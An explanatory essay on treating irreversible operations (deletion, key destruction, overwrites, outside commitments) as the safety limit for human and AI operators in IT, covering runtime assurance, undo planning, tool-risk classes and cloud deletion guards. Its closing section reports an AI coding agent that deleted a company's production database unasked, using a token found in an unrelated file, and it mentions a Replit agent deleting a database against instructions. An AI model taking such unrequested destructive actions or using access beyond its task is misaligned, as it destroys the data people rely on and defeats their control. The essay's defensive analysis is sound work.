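# Irreversible operations as the boundary of safe IT operations

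## What a safety envelope is and why irreversible operations might mark its edge

A safety envelope is the set of conditions a system must stay within, whatever its operator or controller is trying to do. The idea comes from aviation, where the envelope marks the speeds and loads an aircraft can withstand. Control engineers later built devices that automatically enforce such limits on machines whose main controller they could not fully verify. IT operations, the work of running an organisation's computers and looking after its data, has no equally obvious limit. One proposal is to set it at irreversible operations, which are those after which the acting party cannot restore an acceptable earlier state within a stated time and cost. The four most important kinds are deleting data, destroying encryption keys, overwriting records and making commitments to outsiders. All other operations could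 be less restricted, because whoever performed them could also undo them.

### From flight limits to runtime assurance

The original envelope is a region on a graph of airspeed against load factor (the lift on the wings as a multiple of the aircraft's weight). Under the US rule for transport aircraft, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* (1964), the structure must be strong enough at every combination of the two on and inside the boundary. Outside the boundary, the structure may deform past the limit load and may break past the ultimate load. Manufacturers generally set the ultimate load 50 percent above the normal limit load, according to Vector's *Outside the Limits* (2019), an article from New Zealand's aviation authority. Airspeed and load factor are the protected variables, the quantities that the envelope keeps within limits. Instruments measure both, and both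 change continuously, so a pilot can usually tell when the aircraft is approaching the edge.

Runtime assurance enforces a limit of this kind automatically. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between a machine and its primary controller, which may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. A much simpler monitor, which engineers have verified, checks each command and replaces any that would make the machine unsafe. The paper opens with an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona in May 2016, in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

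The plainest design, called Simplex, switches between two controllers. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives it as a short formula:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \begin{cases} u_{\text{des}} & \text{if the predicted next state lies in } C_S \\ u_{\text{b}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u_{\text{des}}$ is the primary controller's command, $u_{\text{b}}$ is the backup controller's command, $u_{\text{act}}$ is the command that reaches the machine, and $C_S$ is the set of safe states. The formula doesn't include the primary controller's objective or inner workings, so engineers can replace that controller without verifying the filter again.

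Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the set $C_S$ from the larger constraint set, which holds every state that breaks no rule at the moment. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour is in the constraint set because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. For a vehicle whose maximum braking is one unit, the highest safe speed at distance $d$ from the wall is $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 4 at distance 8 and 2 at distance 2. A state is safe if some recovery remains available from it, which Hobbs and colleagues call always having a "Plan B". *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the test from collisions to later goals. After a given command, the vehicle must still be able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget.

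An envelope also has to avoid interfering with normal work. The designers of the F-16 system ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. One pilot in their studies thought a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A narrow boundary is appealing in IT largely for the same reason, since operators who face constant interruptions find ways around them.

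### Why computer systems lack an obvious limit

The main things IT operators can lose are data and the means of reading it. A database is an organised store of records that programs read and change. A replica is a second, live copy of a database that follows every change, including mistaken deletions. A snapshot is a frozen image of a disk or database at one moment, often stored in the same system as the original, while a backup is a copy kept for restoration, preferably elsewhere. Many organisations rent their computers from a cloud provider and create or destroy them through a cloud interface, a set of commands that programs send over the network. An access token is a string of characters that proves a program's permission to send these commands, and it works for anyone who holds it. An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface.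 The recovery point is the moment to which an operator can restore the data, with later changes lost, and the recovery time is how long the restoration takes.

A monitor could track quantities such as free disk space, processor load or money spent per hour, but none of them measures how close an organisation is to losing its customer records. A database of ten million records is intact until someone sends the command that deletes it, and no gradual decline comes first. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for vetting the infrastructure changes that AI agents request, notes that runtime shields usually guard continuous or reactive controllers against breaking formal constraints on the state, whereas a change to a cloud system is a single discrete step, and the problem may lie in its meaning. Fokou (2026) gives the standard example in *PARALLAX*, where deleting a temporary file and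 deleting a configuration file are the same action with very different consequences.

Listing the mistakes in advance does not help much either. For agents built on language models, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the possible failures are open-ended and that designers cannot enumerate them. If that is right, a limit has to be based on an operation's effects, because nobody can predict every bad reason an agent might have for performing it.

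IT is easier to keep safe than an aircraft in one respect, because refusing a deletion usually leaves the data where it was. Blocking the controls of a diving aircraft does not stop the dive, so aviation needs a backup controller that can fly. In the model used in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of checks on AI agents, a blocked call has no external effect and so can never add a violation. The model leaves out delays and retries, and in real systems a refusal can cause problems of its own, such as stopping a data migration halfway.

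### What it means to undo an operation

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines reversibility relative to a principal, the actor whose existing authority and recovery tools are in question, rather than as a property of a command alone. It sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the prior state must exist, the principal must be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed log of a deleted table may satisfy the first requirement and still leave the principal with no way to rebuild the table.

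Practical definitions also need a time limit, a cost limit and an accepted difference from the earlier state. The accepted difference matters even in small cases. When Waghmare and Sufi created and then deleted a table in SQLite, a common small database program, an empty internal table remained. Most users would not care, but the database had not returned exactly to its earlier state.

These parts fit into one formula. Let $s$ be the state before an operation $o$, and $s_o$ the state it leaves. Let $\text{Reach}_p(s_o, T, C)$ be the set of states that principal $p$ can bring about from $s_o$ within time $T$ and at a cost of at most $C$, using access that $p$ already has. Let $d(x, s)$ measure how far a state $x$ differs from $s$ in the respects that matter, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference the principal accepts. Then

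$$o \text{ is reversible for } p \iff \text{some } x \in \text{Reach}_p(s_o, T, C) \text{ has } d(x, s) \le \varepsilon.$$

"State" has to include what outsiders know and hold. Once a customer has read an email, no action can restore a state in which they have not read it. A refund returns the money, but the payment and the refund both remain on the customer's statement. The refund is an example of compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it. Whether compensation counts as undoing depends on $\varepsilon$.

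Suppose an engineer deletes a long text file at 10:00, with one hour to recover it and no budget beyond the engineer's own time.

| Saved copy | What the engineer can reach by 11:00 | Accepted difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No state that contains the text | One hour of edits | Irreversible |
| From 09:00, in the engineer's own folder | The text as it stood at 09:00 | One hour of edits | Reversible |
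| From 09:00, in the engineer's own folder | The text as it stood at 09:00 | None | Irreversible if anyone edited the file after 09:00 |
| From 09:00, on a system only a colleague can use | Nothing without the colleague | One hour of edits | Irreversible for the engineer; reversible for the company if the colleague acts in time |

The command is identical in all four rows. A gate that reads only the command cannot tell them apart.

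The formula can misjudge recovery when several people work on the same data. If a colleague saves a new file under the old name at 10:30, restoring the 09:00 copy destroys the colleague's work, yet it counts as a success when measured against $s$. Waghmare and Sufi ran 48 small trials on text files to see how often this happens. Restoring the whole saved file recovered the original contents but erased later work in both scenarios where someone had written in the meantime. A method that merges the versions kept both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve. It would be better to compare the result not with $s$ but with the state that would now exist if the operation had never happened. AI safety researchers had encountered the same problem some years earlier.

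### Learned resets and penalties for lost options

Interest in reversibility began with robots that learn by trial and error and get stuck. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies (rules for choosing actions) side by side, one to do a task and one to return to the starting position. Before each action by the task policy, the program checked the reset policy's estimate of its chances of getting back afterwards. If the estimate fell below a threshold, the program blocked the action and the reset policy took over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 percent without slowing learning. A simulated arm that pushes a puck reached the usual performance with half as many manual resets.

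The method could not test for irreversibility with certainty. It treated a state as irreversible once the reset policy had failed a set number of times, and an imperfect reset policy could miss dangerous states early in training. Such errors are tolerable in a simulator, but the operator of a live database cannot let an agent learn by trial and error which deletions are permanent.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted agents to avoid needless damage that nobody had thought to forbid. They defined how reachable state $y$ is from state $x$ as

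$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and the discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. The obvious penalty is $1 - R$, measured from the present state back to some baseline state.

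That penalty misfires. Breaking one vase makes the baseline unreachable and so does breaking a hundred, which means that after the first vase the agent has nothing left to lose. A flat ban on irreversible acts fares no better, since an agent under such a ban could never break eggs for an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtracted the penalty from the task's reward, so that a large enough benefit could outweigh it, and they replaced plain unreachability with relative reachability. This is the average loss of reachability over all states $y$, comparing the present state $x$ with the baseline $b$:

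$$d_{RR}(x; b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y \in S} \max\big(R(b; y) - R(x; y),\ 0\big).$$

In one test, an agent could push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route that left the box recoverable. Agents under the plain penalty chose the corner, while agents under relative reachability chose the longer route. The choice of baseline mattered just as much. When the baseline was the starting state, agents under relative reachability took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a person from eating it, because eating is also irreversible. The remedy was to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at its last step.

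Relative reachability never became a practical safeguard in its exact form because it requires computing whether every state can be reached from every other, which is infeasible beyond toy grids. Turner and colleagues generalised it in 2019 as attainable utility, which penalises changes in how well an agent could pursue a range of other goals. Once language models began to operate real tools, the emphasis moved from training the agent to checking its calls. Fokou has the system save the state before a destructive action. Waghmare and Sufi label tools in advance by how far their effects can be put right, and they describe another system, POLAR, that searches for a sequence of inverse actions at run time and rejects calls that score too low.

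### The proposal and its main rival

The case for irreversible operations as the edge of the envelope rests on three premises.

1. Mistakes that an operator can undo cost only time.
2. The operations that an operator cannot undo are few and recognisable.
3. A gate can check for them without knowing what the operator intends.

If all three hold, restricting only those operations caps the lasting damage any human or AI operator can do, without restricting the rest of the work.

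The idea that recoverable mistakes only lose time comes from robot learning. Eysenbach and colleagues worked from the intuition that reversible sequences of actions are safe because the agent can always return to its original state. This is nearly true for a simulated robot, because nobody depends on it while it recovers, but people do depend on IT systems during recovery. Waghmare and Sufi warn that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before the compensation takes effect, so they don't use reversibility as a proxy for severity. For example, a hospital that takes four hours to restore its records system gets its data back, but its patients go without that data in the meantime.

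The share of operations that are irreversible depends on which operations are counted. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. They put 333 tools in the lowest of five classes, for calls that only read, and 115 in the highest, which includes any intended delivery of content to outsiders. Irreversible tools therefore make up about a fifth of the total, but more than half of the 203 tools that do more than read. The labels are drafts, and choosing the right label is not easy. A co-author reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. The reviewed rating matched the draft for 75 tools and was higher for 67.

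A label can also be wrong in some contexts. The draft marked a commit in Git, the program many developers use to record versions of their code, as fully restorable, but during an unfinished merge the documented way of undoing it failed to restore everything. The gate also did not provide the hoped-for freedom in a replay of 1,209 harmless agent runs. It would have stopped for approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for a simpler rule based on reading and writing. The gate also stopped for operations that could be compensated for and treated reading the web as a possible leak, so a narrower list might do better.

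The premise about intent is the one most like runtime assurance. The engineer at GitLab who deleted a production database in 2017 was trying to fix it, and the AI agent that deleted one on Replit's platform in 2025 had been told to change nothing. A gate that checks only the operation would have treated the two alike. Ray shows that a gate acting before an irreversible call can enforce a policy exactly only if every breach happens at a definite step and the gate can recognise that step from the record so far and the proposed call. A daily cap on payments to each recipient meets this condition, as does a rule that nothing is sent after a user withdraws access. A rule against emailing personal information to strangers depends on a judgement about meaning, and any fallible judge who lets fewer breaches through will, at some point, block more harmless messages. By the same reasoning, a gate can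 reliably detect that a call deletes a database, but deciding whether anybody still needs that database takes a fallible judgement.

The main alternative to the proposed list of commands is to require that a recent, separate, tested copy of the data exist. The protected variables are then the age of the newest copy that has passed a trial restoration and that copy's independence from the original system. An organisation might require that the age never exceed 24 hours and that no credential able to delete the original can also delete the copy. This is closer to the aviation model, because Hobbs and colleagues also define safety in terms of states, not commands. In terms of the formula above, the copy keeps the earlier state within reach, so requiring one protects reversibility itself. The requirement also covers ways of losing data that nobody thought to list.

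Testing whether a copy can be restored takes time, so the operator knows only that it could be restored at the last test. Restoring a copy also doesn't undo a payment or message that has already been sent.

A list of forbidden commands and a condition that requires a tested copy can disagree about the same act. The list forbids deleting an old disk even if a copy of its contents passed its test this morning, while the copy condition allows it. The list allows switching off the nightly backup job, since anyone can switch it on again, but this breaches the copy condition a day later, when the next backup is missing. A mistaken email to ten thousand customers is on the list as an external commitment, but the state of the backups has no bearing on it.

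## Deciding which operations cannot be undone

Before a safety limit can forbid certain commands or require a tested copy, somebody has to decide which of a system's operations its operators can reverse. Brown and Patterson's *Rewind, Repair, Replay*, a design for computer services with a built-in undo, calls this decision "non-trivial". The names of commands are a poor guide. For example, "start" may not fully reverse "stop" on a rented server, because the server can come back with a different network address, and machines that relied on the old address will no longer find it. A more careful approach is to describe exactly what each operation does and have a program search for a way to reverse it.

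### Searching for a way back

In *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) aimed to give customers of Amazon Web Services, a large cloud provider, an undo facility without changing the provider's commands, because a few wrong calls to a cloud interface can easily delete a disk in live use. In *Supporting Undoability in System Operations*, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013) explain why this is difficult. A customer can't copy yesterday's configuration back, because the provider accepts only a fixed set of commands. Reversing recent commands one by one may also fail, since some have no direct opposite and others work only when related resources are in the right condition.

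Their program therefore records a checkpoint, a description of the customer's machines, disks and addresses at one moment. When the administrator asks for a rollback, an AI planner searches for a sequence of ordinary commands that leads from the current state back to the checkpoint. The planner is a search program, not a language model, and it builds the sequence from a list of possible actions. It also prepares alternatives in case a command fails.

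The planner needs a description of what every operation does, so the researchers modeled 35 Amazon operations. For each operation, the model gives a precondition, which must hold before the operation can run, and an effect, which holds afterwards. The precondition for deleting a disk is that the disk is available and has not permanently failed. The effect is that the disk is either deleted and unavailable, or has permanently failed. No operation in the model makes a deleted disk available again, so the planner cannot find a way to undo the deletion.

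The 2013 work added a check that administrators can run before they do anything. Let $\text{Pre}(a)$ be the set of states in which operation $a$ can run, and $\text{Post}(a, s)$ the set of states that may result when it runs in state $s$. Then

$$a \text{ is reversible} \iff \text{for all } s \in \text{Pre}(a) \text{ and } s' \in \text{Post}(a,s), \text{ some plan leads from } s' \text{ to } s.$$

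The program turns each pair of states into a planning problem, and the operation fails the check if the planner cannot solve every problem. Weber and colleagues describe a pass as a formal guarantee that an administrator can undo any sequence of such operations. The test is stricter than the earlier definition of reversibility, which concerned a single starting state, but it does not limit the time or cost of undoing an operation and ignores what outsiders have learned.

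Almost no operation would pass the check if undoing it had to restore every detail. A new server, for instance, never gets the old one's creation time. The administrator therefore lists the properties that must be restored, and the check ignores the rest. *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), a patent on the method, gives the example of permanently shutting down a rented server. The shutdown is reversible for a customer who only needs another server built from the same disk image, since they can launch one at any time. It is irreversible for a customer who needs the same public address, because someone else may have taken it. Each customer's list of properties serves the same purpose as the accepted difference $\varepsilon$ in the earlier formula.

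Weber and colleagues replace deletion with a "pseudo-delete". The disk stays in place while the program treats it as deleted, an undelete operation can bring it back, and a separate commit command carries out the real deletion. That deletion still cannot be undone, but the administrator has until the commit to notice a mistake. Wada and Weber also describe a mode in which the system hides or replaces every irreversible operation, so that the user can always return to the state before the last command.

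Weber and colleagues tested the check on the full model, replacing deletions with pseudo-deletes and leaving out permanent failures and a few properties. The check solved 1,330 planning problems in 11.0 seconds, an average of 38 problems per operation. An administrator needs to repeat the check only when the list of properties changes. The researchers also confirmed that they could undo some of their own routine jobs, such as expanding a disk or adding a server to a database. No practical case needed an undo plan of more than 20 steps. Carrying out a ten-step plan takes about 145 seconds, longer than checking the model. *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work, spreads planning over parallel processes to keep search time from growing exponentially.

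The formal guarantee was weaker than it sounded. In *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), Daum, Torralba, Weber and colleagues point out that the check saved time by setting every fact it treated as irrelevant to false. It could therefore miss a state in which one of those facts prevented the undo, and wrongly pass the operation. This never happened with the Amazon model, but the check did wrongly fail operations such as starting a server, because it included impossible states unless someone specified that a stopped server has no address attached. The replacement method leaves unknown facts unknown and lets the undo plan branch on them. It classified every operation correctly in about 15 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for the older check.

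Daum and colleagues also tried a looser test, which an operation passes if the operator can afterwards reach a state at least as good as the old one. Creating an autoscaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, failed the strict test but passed this one. The looser test is often more useful for a safety limit, since few operators mind if something extra is left over.

A bigger problem is that the model records whether a disk exists and which server uses it, but not what the disk contains. Weber and colleagues left the internal state of resources to future work. An administrator could reverse every change to a database server and still not recover the records that a bad command overwrote. The model also excludes permanent failures. Wada and Weber mention resources that stay in the "initializing" state indefinitely, stop responding to commands and need human intervention.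 The planner is therefore good for taking stock of servers, addresses and their connections, but much less useful for the data that an organisation most fears losing.

### Five classes of tool

Waghmare and Sufi rely on labels instead of search. They drafted a registry with AI assistance that assigns each tool to one of five classes. When an agent proposes a call, a simple program looks up the tool's class.

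| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy for an agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since the call changes no external state | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
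| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | No action can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never act without explicit authorisation | 115 |

A tool belongs in R1 only if it meets all three requirements for exact restoration given earlier. Otherwise, its class depends on which requirements it fails. If only a colleague can write the old state back, the operation is R3. If the agent deliberately sends the content to an outsider, the operation is R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. An incidental notification, such as the automatic email that some programs send when a file changes, does not raise the class. R3 also includes every change to access rights, credentials or availability, however easy it is to reverse, so the class mixes difficulty of recovery with type of effect. Waghmare and Sufi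 acknowledge this as a limitation of their scheme.

The classifier errs on the side of caution. A tool with several effects takes the class of its worst one, and an unlabelled tool counts as R4. A rule can lower the class for particular inputs, but only if it recognises a narrow form known to be harmless. The absence of alarming words is not enough. For example, a database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. The program gave the expected class in all 738 checks of these rules. The expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks show that the program follows them but don't test whether they are right.

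Sufi's review of a sample of the tools is the only human test of the labels. Agreement was high at the two ends of the scale, where the review confirmed 28 of 34 tools as R0 and 30 of 34 as R4, but there was almost none in between. Of the 31 tools that the draft labeled restorable (R1), the review kept one in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4.

The overall match rate of 51 percent understates agreement across the whole registry because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its size gives about 74 percent. Neither figure measures accuracy, since the reviewer helped write the paper and saw the AI's suggestions, some of which were wrong. For example, the AI put a browser search tool in R0 because it had missed an option that writes the results to a file.

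The direction of the changes matters more than the match rate for a limit drawn around irreversible operations. The review moved 35 tools into R4 and four out of it. Scaling these changes up to the registry in the same way would raise the irreversible share from 21 percent to about 31 percent. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery, so two careful people could label the same tool differently even if both understood what it does. The premise that irreversible operations are recognisable holds well for clear cases, but many tools are ambiguous.

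### The tools' own safety hints

Labelling hundreds of tools by hand is slow, but many already carry hints that their makers attached through the Model Context Protocol. One hint marks a tool as read-only, another says it may be destructive, and a third marks it as "open-world", meaning that it deals with outside parties or systems. A malicious or careless maker can label any tool read-only. The protocol's specification, in the revision of 25 November 2025 that Waghmare and Sufi used, cautions that hints are untrustworthy unless their source is trusted.

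Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes to compare them with their own labels. A read-only tool became R0, and any other open-world tool became R4. The remaining tools became R3 if the hint marked them as destructive and R1 otherwise. No combination yields R2, because the hints do not cover compensation. They also omit who has the authority to restore the old state and how long deleted data stays recoverable.

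For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, the hints gave a different class from the draft label in the registry. The hints were mostly more cautious, giving a higher class in 85 cases and a lower one in 33. But those 33 include 14 of the 98 comparable tools that the draft put in R4. Ten of the 14 had read-only hints, and the hints for the other four translated to R1. An operator who relied on the hints alone, and required approval from R2 upwards, would let an agent use all 14 without asking. Some of these draft labels may be wrong, but it is still safer to review a tool with a read-only hint than to skip the review.

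### Where another scheme draws the line

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions change nothing outside the agent, reversible ones have an exact inverse, compensable ones have an acceptable remedy, and irreversible ones have no remedy or only a prohibitively expensive one. The scheme resembles R0 to R4 with one class missing, but the two classify a sent email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable because the agent can send a correction, whereas Waghmare and Sufi put it in R4.

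Each choice suits its purpose. Zhai and colleagues want to know whether an agent can still satisfy a user who changes an instruction halfway through a task. A correction can fix an email that gave the wrong time for a meeting, but not one that contained a list of salaries. Since the command to send is the same for both, a safety limit must either treat both as irreversible or depend on what they contain.

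Zhai and colleagues are also less strict about exact restoration. They give creating and deleting a file as an example of inverse actions. Deleting a new file does undo its creation, but recreating a deleted file restores its contents only if someone kept them. Their experiments do not test such judgements, because the simulated tools came already classified. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) uses only three labels (reversible, compensatable and irreversible) in an interface that warns users which completed steps a rollback could not put right.

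### One command, three copies

All of these schemes assign a class to an operation, but the right class often depends on the operation's target. At a hypothetical company with a customer database, a replica and no backups, an engineer makes a scratch copy of the database at 09:00 to test a new report. The command to be classified deletes every table in whichever database the engineer is connected to. The company can tolerate four hours of repair work but no lost orders.

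If the command is run on the scratch copy, the engineer spends an hour copying the original again. The new copy has slightly newer data, which is just as good for testing. The command is therefore R2 here, provided that the engineer has permission to read the original and had not saved any results in the scratch copy.

Suppose next that the engineer is connected to the replica, which accepts the command without passing it on to the original. Staff can rebuild the replica in three hours, so this is also R2. During those hours the company has no second copy, and a failure of the original would be permanent.

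When run on the original, the command is R4 if the scratch copy is already gone. The replica does not protect against this command, because it follows the original and deletes its own tables seconds later. If the scratch copy still existed, the company could recover the data as it stood at 09:00, but it would lose every order since then, which is more than it can accept.

An operation's class can change even if nobody edits the inventory. If the original breaks down, the replica becomes the only copy, and deleting its tables moves from R2 to R4. A useful entry for this command would therefore include a condition, such as "R2 if a recent, independent copy exists, otherwise R4". Waghmare and Sufi's software accepts similar conditions for saved copies. The gate must receive confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. Without that confirmation, the call goes back to its original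 class.

Closing a browser tab is a real example of the same problem. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into test pages, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. When the page saved nothing, reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text from an editor that supports formatting was lost in all three. The registry lists closing a tab as R3 and the reviewer rated it R4, although the results ranged from full recovery to none.

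Weber and colleagues had already distinguished two ways of handling such cases. An offline check considers every situation in which an operation might run, including many that never occur, so it rejects operations that would usually be harmless. An online check considers only the system's current state, but causes a delay while the program determines that state. For deletions, the delay is usually worth accepting, because an offline check would block an engineer from clearing a scratch copy as well as from erasing the original.

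### Reversible steps that end in permanent loss

Checking operations one at a time can also miss a loss that builds up over several steps. For example, a storage service might have two separate protections. Versioning keeps a file's earlier contents whenever someone overwrites or deletes it, and a retention window keeps deleted files for 30 days. The owner looks for missing files once a week, so a deletion may go unnoticed for seven days. If the window is $W$ days long and the owner notices the deletion after $t$ days, the file is recoverable when versioning is on or $t \le W$.

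| Step | Versioning | Retention window | A file deleted at this point and missed after seven days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | 30 days | Recoverable in two ways |
| Turn off versioning | Off | 30 days | Recoverable from the deleted files |
| Shorten the window | Off | 1 day | Lost |

An agent told to cut storage costs might turn off versioning, shorten the recovery window for deleted files, and then delete some large files. If it took only one or two of these steps, it could still undo them. Changing either setting loses no files by itself and can be reversed with one command, and a file deleted under the original settings can be recovered for weeks. After all three steps, the files are gone within a day or so, and restoring the settings does not bring them back. Someone who labelled the operations while both protections were on would have considered all three safe.

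Wada and Weber's method treats a set of operations as reversible if each operation can be reversed from every state in which it can run. Deletion doesn't meet this condition, because it can run when versioning is off and the recovery window is short. The offline check would therefore mark deletion as irreversible from the beginning and stop harmless deletions too. An online check would allow deletions while a protection remained and stop them once none did.

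Another approach is to track what the agent has done. Waghmare and Sufi's software does this for leaks. Once an agent has read data, any later call that could send data out counts as R4 unless every destination is on an approved list. A similar rule could track weakened protections, but if it covered only one session, it would miss steps that different people or agents took on different days. Reading the current settings before each deletion avoids that problem, because the settings reflect earlier changes no matter who made them.

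A check on deletions still fails if the steps come in another order. Suppose versioning is already off, the recovery window is 30 days, and someone deletes a file on Monday. The check correctly classifies the file as recoverable and allows the deletion. On Tuesday someone else shortens the window to one day. If the service applies the new window to files that are already deleted, it erases Monday's file that night. A settings change that did not name any file made the loss permanent. The inventory therefore has to include commands that weaken a protection, and a gate has to check which deleted files or old versions such a command would erase before accepting it.

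## Making deletion slow and recoverable

Cloud providers offer two kinds of guard against mistaken deletion. Some block a deletion until a person confirms it or removes a setting. Others accept the request but wait before erasing the data, so the deletion can still be cancelled. Both kinds can fail when a deletion is requested through a route the guard doesn't cover. In April 2026, an AI agent used such a route to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small software company.

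### Guards that refuse the request

A confirmation prompt is the weakest guard. On the provider's dashboard, the website where customers manage their rented machines, the user must click again or type the disk's name before deleting it. This stops a stray click, but anyone with permission to delete the disk can also answer the prompt. Programs usually bypass it because they send commands directly to the cloud interface. Railway, the provider that PocketOS used, has a more careful version called staged changes. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a customer's edits collect in a list and take effect only when someone deploys them. A direct call to delete a disk skipped that list too.

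Terraform is a widely used program that creates, changes or destroys servers and databases to match a file describing what an organisation wants. If a database's entry in that file includes the prevent_destroy setting, Terraform reports an error instead of carrying out any plan that would destroy the database, including a plan to replace it because someone edited a property that Terraform cannot change in place. Anyone who can edit the file can remove the setting, and it is easy to do so by accident. Deleting the database's whole entry also deletes the setting, and Terraform will then plan to destroy the database. The setting also has no effect on deletions that people make outside Terraform.

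Deletion protection is stronger because the provider enforces it, whichever tool the request comes from. On Amazon's managed database service, a request to delete a protected database fails. However, anyone with permission to modify the database can switch the protection off, so a program with broad rights can still delete it with two calls instead of one. The protection also covers only the database server as a whole, so a user who has logged in with sufficient rights can still delete every table.

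Resource locks separate the right to delete something from the right to unlock it. In Microsoft's Azure cloud, a delete lock on a group of resources covers everything in the group. Owners can remove locks, but an agent with the credentials of a contributor, the standard role for people who create and delete resources, cannot. Azure's locks apply only to commands that manage resources, so a delete lock on a storage account protects the account but not the files inside. Locks also don't prevent someone from cancelling the subscription, the parent account that holds the resources. Azure then deactivates the resources and erases them after a waiting period, so only the delay protects the data.

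### Guards that postpone the erasure

Soft delete hides data at once, like the pseudo-delete described earlier, but then erases it automatically after a waiting period. Its value therefore depends on how long that period lasts and who can shorten it. NetApp, which makes storage systems, keeps a deleted volume (a virtual disk) in a recovery queue for at least 12 hours by default. Railway waits 48 hours. According to AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin*, Amazon's Recycle Bin holds a deleted volume until its retention period expires, but only if the customer has already set up a rule that covers it. Other providers have no waiting period. Akamai's *Delete a volume* warns that deleting a volume through its interface cannot be undone.

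A long recovery window offers little protection if users can end it with their next command. Roboflow, which hosts tools for training image-recognition models, keeps deleted projects in a trash folder for 30 days, but users can empty the trash immediately, according to Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*.

Delayed purging prevents that by fixing the date of erasure. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a Railway customer reported that every method of deleting a volume appeared to work but left the volume in place, and asked staff to erase it. According to an automated reply, one of the attempts had worked and the volume was in a 48-hour window before erasure, which even staff could not shorten. A fixed two-day window protects better against a hasty agent than a thirty-day window that the agent can end by itself.

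Fixed delays inconvenience people who meant to delete something. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a customer had removed a service and wanted to reinstall it, but the deleted volume still counted towards the storage allowance. The customer asked how to force the deletion. Agreeing to such requests would again allow the immediate, permanent deletion that the delay was meant to prevent, so it would be better for the provider to exclude deleted data from the allowance during the delay.

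A volume can also remain scheduled for deletion after a customer reattaches it. In *cancel deletion of reattached Postgres volume*, egartei5 had accidentally deleted a database service, recreated it and attached the old volume. The website was working again, but the volume was still due for permanent deletion on 12 August. Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, and an automated reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* describes that link as the correct way to recover a volume. Without the link, egartei5 would have lost the database again.

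### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, a code editor that can act on its own, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the founder described what happened in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

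The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume at Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single delete call, and Railway immediately erased the volume, which held the live production database that customers relied on. By Crane's account, the deletion took nine seconds and removed the volume's backups too.

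The previous August, Railway (2025) had announced a way to recover deleted volumes. Its 48-hour delay would have helped, but it covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Deletions made through the API took effect at once, and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warned that the API call would permanently delete the volume and its data.

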